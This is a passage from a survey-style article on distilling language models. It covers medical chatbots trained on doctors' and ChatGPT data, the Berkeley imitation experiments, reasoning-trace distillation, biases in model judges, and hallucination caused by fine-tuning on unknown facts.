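To separate the effects, the researchers trained one model on the doctors' data alone and another on ChatGPT's alone. They also tested the mixed model before the second stage. The May paper's evidence comes from one question, asked by a user with small blisters on the palms and peeling fingertips. The mixed model asked no questions before the second stage but afterwards asked about duration, other symptoms and allergies. Zhang and colleagues suggested that ChatGPT's data had initially drowned out the doctors'.

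The December paper repeats this finding in almost the same words, but its new example, a user with diarrhoea who suspects milk, contradicts it.

| Training | Asked about the blisters? (May) | Asked about the diarrhoea? (December) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors' data only | Yes | No |
| ChatGPT's data only | No | No |
| Both, before the second stage | No | Yes |
| Both, after the second stage | Yes | Yes |

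One answer from each model cannot show how often that model asks questions. The two papers also used different base models, so both examples may be accurate without being typical.

In the blisters example, the finished model, which produces doctor-like questions, wrongly attributes the suspected blistering eczema to a viral infection. The other three models' answers do not contain this error, and the researchers do not comment on it. One case is weak evidence about whether the second stage harmed accuracy in general, but it shows that a more doctor-like manner can come with a factual error.

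The December paper used GPT-4 to compare each model with ChatGPT on 100 single questions and 100 dialogues. The win rates below count a tie as half a win.

| Training | Single questions | Dialogues |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors' data only | 0.385 | 0.64 |
| ChatGPT's data only | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| Both, before the second stage | 0.505 | 0.645 |
| Both, after the second stage | 0.575 | 0.66 |

In dialogue, the doctors' data accounted for nearly all of the finished model's performance. A model trained on that data alone came within two points of the finished one, while the model trained on ChatGPT's data did worse than ChatGPT itself. On single questions, the model trained on ChatGPT's data did better than the one trained on doctors' data. This makes sense because a model that asks a question there never gets a reply, and terse answers compare poorly with full ones. The second training stage added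 7 points on single questions but only 1.5 in dialogue, where asking questions matters most. With 100 cases, each rate has a standard error of four or five points, so the 21-point gap in dialogue between the two kinds of data is probably real, but the 1.5-point gain may be due to chance.

The evidence for mixing the two sources is therefore stronger than the evidence for the second stage. Neither source alone did well in both settings, and the plain mixture roughly matched or beat the better source in each.

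### The physicians' votes

Physicians compared answers from the 7-billion-parameter HuatuoGPT with those from other models, without knowing which model had written which. They considered the accuracy of the diagnosis, the treatment and the prescription. On 100 single questions, they preferred HuatuoGPT to ChatGPT by 52% to 48%, and GPT-4 to HuatuoGPT by 89.5% to 10.5%. In multi-turn dialogue, they preferred HuatuoGPT to ChatGPT by 58% to 42%.

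If a model's true share of preferences is $p$, the standard error of its share in $n$ comparisons is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For 52% of 100 questions, the standard error is 5 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of about 42% to 62%. A fair coin would give at least 52 heads in 100 throws about 38% of the time, so the result is no evidence that HuatuoGPT was better than its teacher. HuatuoGPT clearly lost to GPT-4, with an interval of roughly 4% to 17%. The physicians saw only 50 of the 100 dialogue cases that GPT-4 graded, so the interval for their dialogue result is wider, from 44% to 72%.

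Sampling error is only part of the uncertainty. In the May study, a single physician judged each pair of models, so one person's taste could decide a whole comparison. For the December paper, three doctors were paid 200 yuan an hour, for a total of 800 yuan. That covers four hours of work, or twelve if each doctor received 800 yuan. The paper's main tables contain 800 comparisons by doctors, some of whole dialogues, so the paid time allows an average of 18 seconds for each, or 54 if the total was twelve hours. Unless the doctors worked well beyond their paid time, they can hardly have checked doses and contraindications carefully.

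The larger model's results let one compare the doctors with GPT-4 as judges. Each cell gives HuatuoGPT's wins, ties and losses.

| Opponent | GPT-4's verdicts | Doctors' verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, single questions | 47 / 21 / 32 | 35 / 32 / 33 |
| GPT-4, single questions | 31 / 17 / 52 | 22 / 24 / 54 |
| ChatGPT, dialogues | 62 / 6 / 32 | 27 / 8 / 15 |
| Ziya-LLaMA-13B, dialogues | 75 / 3 / 22 | 21 / 14 / 15 |

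On single questions the doctors again saw no difference between HuatuoGPT and ChatGPT. In dialogue they leaned towards HuatuoGPT by 27 to 15. If they had no real preference, a split at least this uneven would still occur about one time in eleven. The last row compares HuatuoGPT with Ziya-LLaMA-13B, a general Chinese assistant from the same family as HuatuoGPT's base model. GPT-4 favoured HuatuoGPT by 75 wins to 22, while the doctors were close to evenly divided.

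### One company's models at almost every step

ChatGPT wrote more than half of the medical training items and polished those that came from doctors. It also scored the answers used to train the reward model. In the evaluation, ChatGPT first sorted the standalone questions by quality and simulated the patient in the dialogues, while GPT-4 gave the automatic grades. Models used as judges can favour related models, but when GPT-4 compared HuatuoGPT's answers with its own, it judged HuatuoGPT no more harshly than the doctors did.

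Shared mistakes are the larger worry. Suppose ChatGPT had wrongly learned that the daily limit for paracetamol is 8 grams. It could put that figure in its own answers and in the doctors' brief replies it expanded. When scoring answers, it would not mark the figure down unless the doctor's reply gave the right one. GPT-4, the stronger model, might catch the error, but the physicians at the end were the first fully independent reviewers.

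Even these evaluators were poorly placed to detect copying, because their task was to say which of two answers was better. When the student has copied an error from its teacher, both answers contain it, so it counts against neither. The student can therefore draw with or beat its teacher in a preference test however many errors it has inherited. Zhang and colleagues did not count inherited errors separately.

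HuatuoGPT had another advantage in the dialogue test because it had been trained on consultations of the same type. The test cases and the doctors' conversations in its training data both came from MedDialog. The researchers warned that such models were not ready for use with patients, mainly because their output is so hard to verify.

### ChatDoctor and AlpaCare

Two English models of the same year divided the work between experts and chatbots differently. *ChatDoctor* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2023) used the two sources in sequence. They fine-tuned LLaMA 7B first on Alpaca's 52,000 examples, to teach it basic conversation, and then on about 100,000 real exchanges between patients and doctors from a consultation website. They avoided synthetic medical dialogues, which they expected to be too specific and too uniform, and removed answers they found to be wrong. The finished system could also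 extract keywords from a question, search Wikipedia or a disease database, and answer from the passages it found. This let it explain a drug approved in March 2023 that ChatGPT did not recognise.

On questions from a second website, ChatDoctor's answers resembled the doctors' slightly more than ChatGPT's did. ChatDoctor scored 0.8446 and ChatGPT 0.8406 on BERTScore, an automatic measure of similarity in meaning. With about 10,000 test questions, chance doesn't plausibly explain the difference, but it is tiny, and a wrong dose would barely change the score. The doctors' answers were also an imperfect standard. One reassures a patient with a one-sided headache that a brain tumour would hurt on both sides and cause vomiting, which is often untrue.

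For *AlpaCare*, Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2023) had a clinician write 167 seed tasks that varied in topic, difficulty, type of task and the kind of person asking. GPT-4 expanded these into about 52,000 tasks, and ChatGPT answered them. A clinician checked 50 of the answers and found 49 correct. That suggests around 1,000 wrong answers in the full set, though a sample this small is compatible with anything from a few dozen to about 5,500.

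AlpaCare improved mostly in how it answered. With GPT-3.5-turbo as judge, it won 53.6% of comparisons with four reference chatbots on patients' questions, while Alpaca won 24.4% and ChatDoctor 14.5%. With Claude 2 as judge, AlpaCare still did better than Alpaca, but by 12 points instead of 29. On MedQA, a test built from medical licensing questions, AlpaCare scored 35.5%, Alpaca 35.7% and ChatDoctor 34.3%. Medical students who compared AlpaCare's 13-billion-parameter version with another medical model preferred its answers more often for helpfulness (69%) than for correctness (54%). Zhang, Tian and colleagues had expected this, because instruction tuning mainly teaches a model to follow requests.

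ChatDoctor's low win rate matches the result of HuatuoGPT's experiment, in which a model trained only on doctors' data also lost to ChatGPT on single questions. Training on real doctors' answers does not guarantee high ratings from an automatic judge, and ChatDoctor's licensing score gives little sign that the training added much knowledge either.

Tuning on short medical questions can also damage other abilities. *MedAlign* (2023) tested models on instructions that clinicians had written about long patient records. In most cases, the general Llama 2 models beat their medically tuned counterparts, which included AlpaCare.

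### Choosing and mixing data in 2025 and 2026

Developers still use the 2023 data sets. *Learnware of Language Models* (2025) built a collection of specialised medical models partly from them. A model tuned on AlpaCare's data averaged 73.90 on a set of medical question-answering tests, and one labelled with both AlpaCare and ChatDoctor averaged 73.16. If the second label means that the model was trained on both data sets, adding doctors' dialogues did not improve scores on these tests. The tests do not measure whether a model asks good questions, which is the skill the doctors' dialogues were meant to teach.

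Other developers have kept HuatuoGPT's two stages but changed what goes into them. *IIMedGPT* (Zhang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) combined instructions for six kinds of real medical tasks with other data. Its second stage used direct preference optimisation, which trains the student on pairs of better and worse answers and needs no separate reward model.

The most careful recent test of mixing training data, by Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) in *Didactic knowledge or Clinical Cases?*, does not compare doctors with chatbots. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B on textbook-style medical material, on patient cases, and on three mixtures of the two. They trained every version on the same number of tokens, a control that HuatuoGPT's comparisons lacked.

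Training on patient cases was useful for more tasks than training on textbooks. On a general test of medical knowledge, Qwen scored 76.9% after textbook training and 76.7% after training on cases. On choosing the main diagnosis from hospital records, it scored 76% and 83%, respectively. On listing the medicines a patient should go home with, it scored 16.2 and 30.2 out of 100. When cases made up a quarter of the data, the diagnosis score was also 83%, but the medication score was 23.0, about halfway between the textbook and case scores. Part of the advantage probably arises because the training cases came from the same hospital database as the diagnosis and medication tests. Fan and colleagues found no ratio that was best for every task and recommend choosing the mixture to suit the intended use.

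General chatbots have since improved at what HuatuoGPT was meant to add. In *Aligning Clinical Needs and AI Capabilities*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 5,000 medical items. Specialist models tended to do better on diagnosis, while large general models often did better on decision support, summarising and multi-turn dialogue. Model size alone did not explain the differences. They suggest sending questions that depend on a diagnosis to a specialist model and leaving the conversation to a general one. In 2023, however, HuatuoGPT had done best against ChatGPT in conversation.

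## The Berkeley imitation experiments: what a student copies from ChatGPT

By the spring of 2023, several groups that had fine-tuned small models on ChatGPT's answers were reporting results close to ChatGPT's own. Vicuna's developers, for example, estimated that it reached 90% of ChatGPT's quality. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) described similar students they had trained at the University of California, Berkeley. Crowd workers rated these students about as highly as ChatGPT, but on tests with known answers, the ones trained on general conversations did no better than their base models, and sometimes did worse.

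### Broad and targeted imitation

The Berkeley group trained some student models to behave like ChatGPT on any request (broad imitation) and others to match it on a single task (targeted imitation).

Imitating ChatGPT broadly requires varied questions, and its users had posted many online along with the answers. The group collected about 50,000 conversations from ShareGPT (a site for sharing chats), about 27,000 answers from a public collection comparing ChatGPT's responses with people's, and 10,000 exchanges from Discord channels. The questions were far more varied than those in Super-NaturalInstructions, so repetitive data can't easily explain the results.

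The group chose Natural Questions, a test of short factual questions answerable from Wikipedia, for targeted imitation. They took ten question-answer pairs from its validation set, showed ChatGPT five at a time, and asked for similar ones until they had 6,000 more. This is a small version of the Self-Instruct loop, with ChatGPT as the teacher.

The student models were GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters and LLaMA with 7 and 13 billion. The researchers varied the amount of ChatGPT text from 0.3 million to 150 million tokens, which let them compare the effect of more data with that of a larger base model.

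### High ratings and flat test scores

For the human evaluation, 71 crowd workers compared answers to 255 new prompts. For each prompt, they saw one answer from ChatGPT and one from a student, without knowing which was which, and chose the better one or called a tie. Three workers rated each pair, and the majority vote decided the result. The researchers had removed coding and non-English prompts because crowd workers could not review them reliably.

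The workers rated about 70% of the students' answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. Because this figure includes ties, an evenly matched student would score well above 50%. It would score 70% if workers called 40% of the pairs ties and split the rest evenly. But a somewhat weaker student, with 50% ties, 20% wins and 30% losses, would also score 70%, so the result is consistent with rough parity but does not establish it.

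Ratings soon levelled off as the researchers added ChatGPT text but kept rising with the size of the base model. GPT-4's comparisons of the same kinds of answers showed the same trends, with a slightly stronger preference for ChatGPT.

The researchers then ran three tests with known answers: Natural Questions, the multiple-choice test MMLU, and HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. Broad imitation improved none of the scores and lowered some, and more data did not help. Scores rose steadily with the size of the base model. Gudibande and colleagues argue that ChatGPT had learned far more from the web than LLaMA, and that a fine-tuning set perhaps a thousand times smaller than the original training text could not close that gap.

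One of their examples shows how a reader could miss this. The prompt asks how actor-critic algorithms improve on REINFORCE. Both are methods of training by reward, but actor-critic methods add a critic, which estimates how good a situation is and makes the training signal less noisy. ChatGPT's answer is mostly correct. The student's answer has the same layout, with an overview, a list of differences and a closing summary, but its content is wrong throughout. For example, it says that standard REINFORCE uses a separate critic for each action, when standard REINFORCE has no critic. ChatGPT described the critic correctly, so the student probably did not copy this error from it. More likely, training induced the error or LLaMA already made it.

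### How closely the students matched ChatGPT's style

To explain the high ratings, the researchers measured how closely the students' answers resembled ChatGPT's. ChatGPT words its answers differently each time, so they also compared a second ChatGPT answer with the first. This comparison, shown in the last column, gives a rough ceiling for the students' similarity to ChatGPT.

| | LLaMA, untrained | 20M tokens | 80M tokens | 150M tokens | Second ChatGPT answer |
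|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 50% | 67% | 81% | 83% |
| Adds a summary paragraph when ChatGPT does | 2% | 40% | 42% | 48% | 55% |
| Word overlap with ChatGPT's answer | 19.5 | 40.4 | 41.9 | 42.5 | 49.2 |
| Correlation with the length of ChatGPT's answer | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Authoritative tone, according to GPT-4 | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% | 98% |

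The length correlation measures how closely the length of a student's answers tracks the length of ChatGPT's, with a maximum of 1. It was near 0 for LLaMA before imitation training and close to 1 for the student trained on 150 million tokens.

Tone changed first, reaching ChatGPT's level by 20 million tokens, when the use of lists was only about halfway there. With all 150 million tokens, the student had covered 97% of the distance to the ceiling on lists and 94% on length, but 77% on word overlap. That lag is unsurprising, because word overlap depends more on content than the other four measures do.

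For a domain model, the most worrying trait to copy is the authoritative tone. ChatGPT answered 31% of Natural Questions correctly, while the broadly trained students managed 10% and 15%. If a student sounds as sure as ChatGPT, readers can't tell from its tone that it is only a third or half as accurate.

### What 6,000 targeted examples changed

The Natural Questions scores, in per cent, separate the two kinds of training:

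| Training | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Broad ChatGPT data | 10 | 15 |
| 6,000 targeted examples | 22 | 27 |

Broad imitation lowered the 7B model's Natural Questions score by 7 points. The model may have forgotten facts, but it may also have lost points for phrasing, because the benchmark counts an answer only if it matches the reference exactly. For a question about when the Los Angeles Dodgers last won the World Series, the reference is "1988", which was true when the dataset was released. A student that answers with a full sentence containing "1988" scores zero. If the 7B model had kept all its knowledge but answered four in ten questions this way, its score would have fallen from 17 to about 10. Gudibande and colleagues attribute the losses to a conflict between conversational training data and the format of the tests.

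The same caution applies to the gains. Targeted training taught the students to reply in a few words, which may account for some of the extra 5 and 7 points. How much depends partly on whether the prompts included worked examples, because without them untrained LLaMA would have been less likely to keep its answers short. The paper is inconsistent about this. Its text mentions three examples per prompt, but the caption of its results table mentions none.

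The 6,000 examples are very unlikely to have contained many of the facts in the test. They probably helped LLaMA produce facts from its earlier training instead. This fits the researchers' view that fine-tuning is a lightweight way to get a model to use knowledge it already has. They add that training on answers from a model with more knowledge may teach a student to guess, which the next section covers.

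Targeted training narrowed the 7B model's gap with ChatGPT from 14 points to 9, and the 13B model's from 11 to 4. Before this training, the 13B model was only 3 points better than the 7B model. The paper's general advice is to invest in better base models instead of more imitation data, but on this narrow task, training on 6,000 well-chosen examples helped more than nearly doubling the model's size, and doing both gave the best result.

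Someone building a cardiology model should therefore collect a few thousand questions that cardiologists or their patients are likely to ask, rather than a hundred thousand general chats. It makes sense to test the base model first on questions with known answers, with worked examples in the prompt so that trouble with the format isn't mistaken for missing knowledge. A small targeted set may be enough to bring out knowledge the base model already has, but if the knowledge is missing, a few thousand answers will probably teach the model only to sound like a cardiologist. Specialists should expect smaller gains than the Berkeley group got, because facts from Wikipedia appear on the web far more often than the dosing of a rarely used heart drug.

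The students also learned to decline prompts much as ChatGPT does, which made their output less toxic. The researchers gave them RealToxicityPrompts, a set of text openings that tend to draw offensive continuations from language models, and scored the results with an automatic toxicity detector. The more ChatGPT text a student had trained on, the less toxic its output was. OpenAI had put considerable work into that behaviour, and the students acquired it without any safety data of their own. However, toxicity can also rise after distillation, as a later section describes.

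### Reasoning traces changed part of the picture

The Berkeley paper concluded that imitation does little for coding, problem-solving or factual knowledge. From early 2025, the conclusion about coding and problem-solving began to look wrong. The new teachers were reasoning models, which write out their reasoning in a long trace before they answer. In 2023, ChatGPT's answers had mostly given a student the solution with a short explanation. A trace also contains the failed attempts, checks and changes of plan.

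The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 largely by rewarding correct final answers. It then fine-tuned smaller models, ranging from 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, on R1's output. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that these surpassed the original instruction-tuned versions. Their training set contained about 600,000 reasoning examples, selected from a larger number of attempts, and 200,000 other examples, according to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026). DeepSeek also tried reinforcement learning directly on smaller models, but the distilled ones did better, according to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026).

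A student could learn a great deal from far fewer traces. In *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL*, Hu, Lu and colleagues (2025) had R1 solve, once each, all 920 problems set between 1983 and 2023 in AIME, an American mathematics competition. They fine-tuned the base version of Qwen2.5-32B on the traces and compared the resulting model with three that other groups had trained from the same base by reinforcement learning, on 8,000 to 57,000 problems. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

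| Test | Base model | Best of the three reinforcement-learning models | Student of R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 16.8 | 50.6 | 61.2 |
| AIME 2025 | 8.3 | 33.3 | 50.0 |
| HMMT 2025 (mathematics) | 1.9 | 20.9 | 34.6 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 34.9 | 57.7 | 60.0 |
| MATH500 | 70.1 | 90.7 | 93.8 |

Better formatting alone cannot plausibly produce these gains, because the base model already answered 70% of MATH500 correctly and so could present a solution. AIME 2025 took place after Qwen2.5 came out, so the base model could not have memorised those problems. The science result is striking because the traces contained only mathematics.

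The student also copied R1's style. Its answers to AIME 2024 averaged nearly 14,000 tokens, against about 1,100 for the base model, and used words such as "wait", "perhaps" and "alternatively", which the base model rarely wrote. To test whether the words themselves were responsible for its performance, Hu and colleagues prevented the student from producing them. Performance fell but remained comparable, and the student's answers expressed changes of approach in other ways. Style and ability are hard to separate in a reasoning trace because a habit of writing "wait" and rechecking the last step, unlike a closing summary paragraph, can change the final answer.

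### Correct traces and useful traces

Checking the traces seems to have mattered little. R1 got 85.4% of the 920 problems right, and Hu and colleagues kept the roughly 134 traces that ended in a wrong answer. In *OpenThoughts*, a project with over 1,000 controlled experiments, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) tested this directly. They generated twice as many answers as they needed, applied various filters, and trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on what remained. For mathematics, the model's average score was 40.0 when it was trained on answers verified by a GPT model and 41.6 when it was trained on a random half of the answers. No filter in any subject was clearly better than keeping everything.

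A model can still learn many sound steps from a wrong solution to a mathematics problem, just as it could learn the right format from a wrong label in Self-Instruct. Sound steps and the right format are not enough for drug doses, where the figure itself has to be right.

The choice of teacher made a clearer difference. R1 beat another reasoning model, QwQ-32B, by 8 points on GPQA Diamond and 23 on a test from an Indian engineering entrance exam. But when the researchers varied the teacher for mathematics, QwQ-32B's students averaged 44.2, compared with 41.6 for R1's. Guha and colleagues therefore used QwQ-32B to produce 1.2 million traces. Their final model averaged 55.3 on twelve tests, compared with 24.0 for a model without the reasoning training.

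Li, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy*, studied what makes one teacher's traces more useful than another's. They gave about 500,000 mathematics problems to a later version of R1 and to OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, and kept only traces with correct final answers. The two resulting training sets covered the same problems.

| Student | Average after R1's traces | Average after gpt-oss-120b's traces |
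|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.5% | 50.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 49.5% | 54.6% |
| Qwen3 8B | 57.4% | 62.7% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 71.5% | 76.3% |

R1's traces were easier to imitate, with training loss falling to between 0.2 and 0.3, compared with about 0.6 for gpt-oss-120b's. But R1 often starts on a new idea before taking the previous one far, and its students learned to do the same and got stuck in side branches. When the researchers removed the traces that branched most, scores rose by 3.6 points on average. Every final answer in the dataset was right, so a developer who checked only the answers would not notice this inefficient habit, and one who judged by training loss would think the worse dataset was the better one.

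### How much of the 2023 conclusion survives

Imitation can improve problem-solving with little data, as training on 920 traces showed. The claim that it cannot was true of chat answers and the LLaMA models of the time, but it is not true in general.

The claim about the base model holds up much better. After training on identical traces from R1, Qwen2.5 7B averaged 20 points more than the slightly larger Llama 3.1 8B, and Qwen2.5 32B averaged 22 points more than the 7B model. Qwen2.5's pre-training included far more text and mathematics than LLaMA's had in 2023, so fine-tuning had more knowledge to draw on. The traces trained the student to apply its mathematics in longer solutions and check its work, which is close to what the Berkeley group meant by fine-tuning as a way of extracting knowledge.

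The reasoning results also offer little evidence that traces supply missing facts. *OpenThoughts* tested models on the multiple-choice part of Humanity's Last Exam, which asks for obscure expert knowledge. The final model scored 10.2%, and none of the seven other small reasoning models in the comparison exceeded 12.4%. The model without reasoning training scored 12.7%. Scores this low could partly reflect chance, and the questions also require reasoning, but the results show no sign of the large gains seen in mathematics.

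The usual dose of paracetamol for a child is 15 milligrams per kilogram, so a child weighing 12 kilograms should get 180 milligrams. A student model trained for medicine that has learned this rule but makes arithmetic mistakes, for example, could benefit a good deal from reasoning traces. If it has learned 30 milligrams per kilogram instead, it would still recommend 360 milligrams, even after multiplying correctly and checking the result.

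### Why graders reward the style

The crowd workers in the Berkeley study were not unusually careless. Earlier work cited in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that readers notice fewer factual errors in an answer that sounds assertive. Some crowd workers barely read at all. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), only 24% of them passed an attention check designed to be simple and visible, even though the researchers had screened them and offered a bonus for passing.

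Language models used as judges often prefer different answers than people do. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, rewrote answers to make one feature more pronounced while keeping the rest as similar as possible. They compared the choices of automatic judges, including reward models, with those of people. The judges chose the version with a list or other visible structure 89.5% of the time and the wordier version 60.1% of the time. Across five features, the judges disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. Chatbots acting as judges differed most from people on length and on vagueness, which here means making many general claims instead of a few specific ones. Such a judge could therefore favour a medical answer that makes no definite claims.

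Layout may now be a bigger problem than length. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five judges pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and one with headings, bullets and bold type. On a sample of the pairs, two people preferred the formatted version 57% of the time on average. Four of the judges preferred it between 73% and 97% of the time, while GPT-4o was close to the people, at 53%. When answers were padded to nearly three times their length, Llama 3.3 and two Gemini models favoured the padded versions, GPT-4o was almost neutral, and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter ones. According to *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026), judges that reason before answering are less easily swayed, but length bias remained strong across the judges it tested.

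A model trained on ChatGPT's answers first learns to copy their lists, length and confident tone. Evaluators biased towards these features will therefore prefer it to its base model, whether or not it has learned any facts.

An evaluator can correct for length statistically. In a simple version, one fits the judge's verdicts to

$$P(\text{student preferred}) = \sigma(q + b\,\Delta), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

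where $\Delta$ is how much longer the student's answer is, in hundreds of words, $b$ is the judge's taste for length and $q$ is what remains. Suppose $q$ is −0.4, $b$ is 0.5, and the student writes 160 words more than its opponent. It then wins $\sigma(0.4)$, or 60%, of comparisons. At equal length it would win $\sigma(-0.4)$, or 40%. The benchmark AlpacaEval 2.0 publishes length-controlled win rates on this principle. The correction can go too far, because some longer answers really are more complete. When Soumik cut good answers short, all five judges preferred the full version at least 88% of the time, as they should.

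The simplest way to control for layout is to put both answers into the same plain format before anyone judges them. Better instructions for the judges also help. Soumik had model judges score each answer against a list of criteria, reason step by step, and repeat the comparison with the answers in the opposite order. If the verdict changed, the result was a tie. Agreement with human verdicts rose by 11.5 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 7.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

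### Judges that favour their own students

Developers often use the same strong chatbot to write the training data and to grade the student model trained on it. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) showed in *Preference Leakage* that this inflates the student's score. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts, and fine-tuned a separate copy of a small base model on each set of answers. All three teachers then judged the students against one another.

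For students A and B with teachers of the same names, the preference leakage score is

$$\text{PLS} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{w_{AA}-\bar w_A}{\bar w_A} + \frac{w_{BB}-\bar w_B}{\bar w_B}\right)$$

where $w_{AA}$ is the win rate that teacher A gives its own student, and $\bar w_A$ is the average of the win rates that the two teachers give that student. If each teacher has its own student winning 62% of the time and the other teacher's student winning 38%, the score is (62 − 50)/50, or 24%. Mistral 7B students of GPT-4o and Gemini came out at almost exactly this level, 23.6%. Students of Llama and Gemini scored 16.4%, and students of GPT-4o and Llama scored −0.1%. The score near zero shows only that GPT-4o and Llama agreed about the two students. If they share the same tastes, both could be biased in the same direction.

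The effect weakened as the judge's relation to the teacher became more distant:

| Judge's relation to the teacher | Preference leakage score |
|---|---|
| The same model | 23.6% |
| The teacher is itself a student of the judge | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| A different model in the same series | 8.9% |
| An older series from the same company | 2.8% |

The judges did not seem to recognise their own students' output. They did about as well as guessing when asked to identify it, though a small classifier trained to tell the three students apart was right 82.4% of the time. Style accounts for part of the bias. When the researchers had another model rewrite the answers to remove stylistic habits, the bias score for GPT-4o and Gemini students fell from 17.5% to 9.0%, but for Llama and Gemini students it fell only from 18.8% to 14.6%. The bias was smallest on questions with definite answers, such as mathematics,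 and it grew with the share of the teacher's text in the training data, with no safe threshold.

Familiarity may explain some of the rest. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) found that judges from four open model families gave text from their own family about twice the probability per token that they gave text from other families. Controlling for this difference removed 61% of the link between family and preference, though that does not prove that familiarity caused the preference. The judged text came from ordinary models, not distilled students, but training on a teacher's answers should also make a student's text more predictable to that teacher.

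They also show how easy it is to mismeasure the bias. A Qwen judge preferred Qwen's answers to those of other families by 16 points, but this gap overstates the bias because Qwen's answers were also the best. The right comparison keeps the candidate fixed and changes the judge. Qwen's answers received 62.0% support from the Qwen judge and an average of 54.4% from the other three, a bias of 7.6 points. Across the four families, the bias ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 points.

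The most direct control is to use a judge unrelated to the teacher, or a panel in which no model family dominates, and to report whether the winner changes with the judge. The judges should also compare each pair of answers in both orders. Soumik found almost no order effect in commercial judges, but the open models that Awuni and colleagues tested reversed their verdict in 55.4% of pairs when the answers were swapped.

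A developer with no independent judge can estimate the judge's bias on pairs of answers that people have already labelled, then adjust its scores. Li, Sun and colleagues tried this on pairs in which one answer came from a student of GPT-4. They measured how much more often the judge wrongly chose the student's answer than wrongly chose its opponent's. Calibration on a separate set of labelled examples reduced this gap from 17.8 to 7.3 points. Neither changing the judge's instructions (18.3) nor paraphrasing the answers (18.7) reduced it, although rewriting had reduced the bias in the earlier experiment.

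Even a perfectly neutral judge may lack the information to identify the correct dose. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* gave a judge external tools for checking claims in long factual answers. On these answers, the judge's verdicts matched the known correct ones more often than human annotators' verdicts did.

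## Fine-tuning on facts the student does not know

Gudibande and colleagues warned that answers from a better-informed teacher may teach a student to guess. Leo Gao had described the same idea, with human demonstrators as the teachers, in a 2021 forum post, *behavior cloning is miscalibrated*. Behaviour cloning means training a model to imitate examples of good behaviour. When the examples come from a person stating facts they know, a model that imitates them without knowing those facts will make up something plausible and state it just as firmly. Gao thought the worst part was that nothing in the output reveals that the model is guessing.

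John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, applied the argument to chatbots' answers in a 2023 talk. According to The Decoder, his example was a training question about the title of the Han Solo spin-off film. If the base model has never come across the answer, "Solo", training on it teaches the model to give a title whether or not it knows one. Schulman predicted that small models trained on ChatGPT's output, as in Alpaca's recipe, would hallucinate more.

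Yoav Goldberg argued in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2023) that a model trained on an answer it doesn't know may memorise that one question and answer, which is harmless but of little use. Or it may generalise and learn to make things up. Goldberg added that a student can also copy a teacher's refusals on questions the student could have answered.

Readers raised two objections to Goldberg's post. The first was that OpenAI's InstructGPT paper had found less hallucination after supervised fine-tuning. But the paper measured this on tasks such as summarising, where the answer should come from a supplied text, while Goldberg's argument is about answers from memory. The second objection, which needed an experiment to resolve, was that fine-tuning changes all of a model's weights, so the model might simply learn the new facts.

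### What a check for truth leaves in the data

Suppose a developer has 1,000 questions about drug doses. The teacher answers all of them, 900 correctly. Before fine-tuning, the student can correctly answer 600 of those 900, so the data contain 100 false answers and 300 true ones that are new to the student.

| Training data | Answers the student knows | True answers it does not know | False answers |
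|---|---|---|---|
| Everything the teacher wrote | 600 | 300 | 100 |
| After removing false answers | 600 | 300 | 0 |
| After removing answers the student does not know | 600 | 0 | 0 |

A pharmacist who checks every answer and makes no mistakes removes the 100 false ones, so the student has no false answers to copy. The 300 true answers that the student doesn't know remain, so the share of answers beyond its knowledge falls only from 40% to a third. If Schulman is right, the student will learn to guess from the checked data nearly as much as from the unchecked data.

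Comparing the teacher's answers with the student's own would remove all 400 without anyone having to check which were false. This works only because the invented student shares none of the teacher's mistakes. The comparison would miss any mistake that both models made.

### How fast a model learns facts that are new to it

*Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) tested how fine-tuning on unknown facts affects a model when every training answer is correct. The experiments used PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, and short questions generated from Wikidata, a public database of facts.

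To find out what the model already knew, they asked it each question with ten different prompts, each containing four worked examples. For each prompt they recorded the answer the model reached by always taking the likeliest next token, plus 16 answers sampled with some randomness. These 170 answers put each fact into one of four categories:

| Category | The base model's answers | Share of facts | Example |
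|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Likeliest answer right with every prompt | 24% | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) |
| Maybe known | Likeliest answer right with some prompts | 23% | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) |
| Weakly known | Right only in some of the random samples | 17% | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (Journalist) |
| Unknown | Never right | 36% | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) |

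The "unknown" label held up well. Even after fine-tuning on other facts, the models answered at most 3.2% of the unknown test questions correctly.

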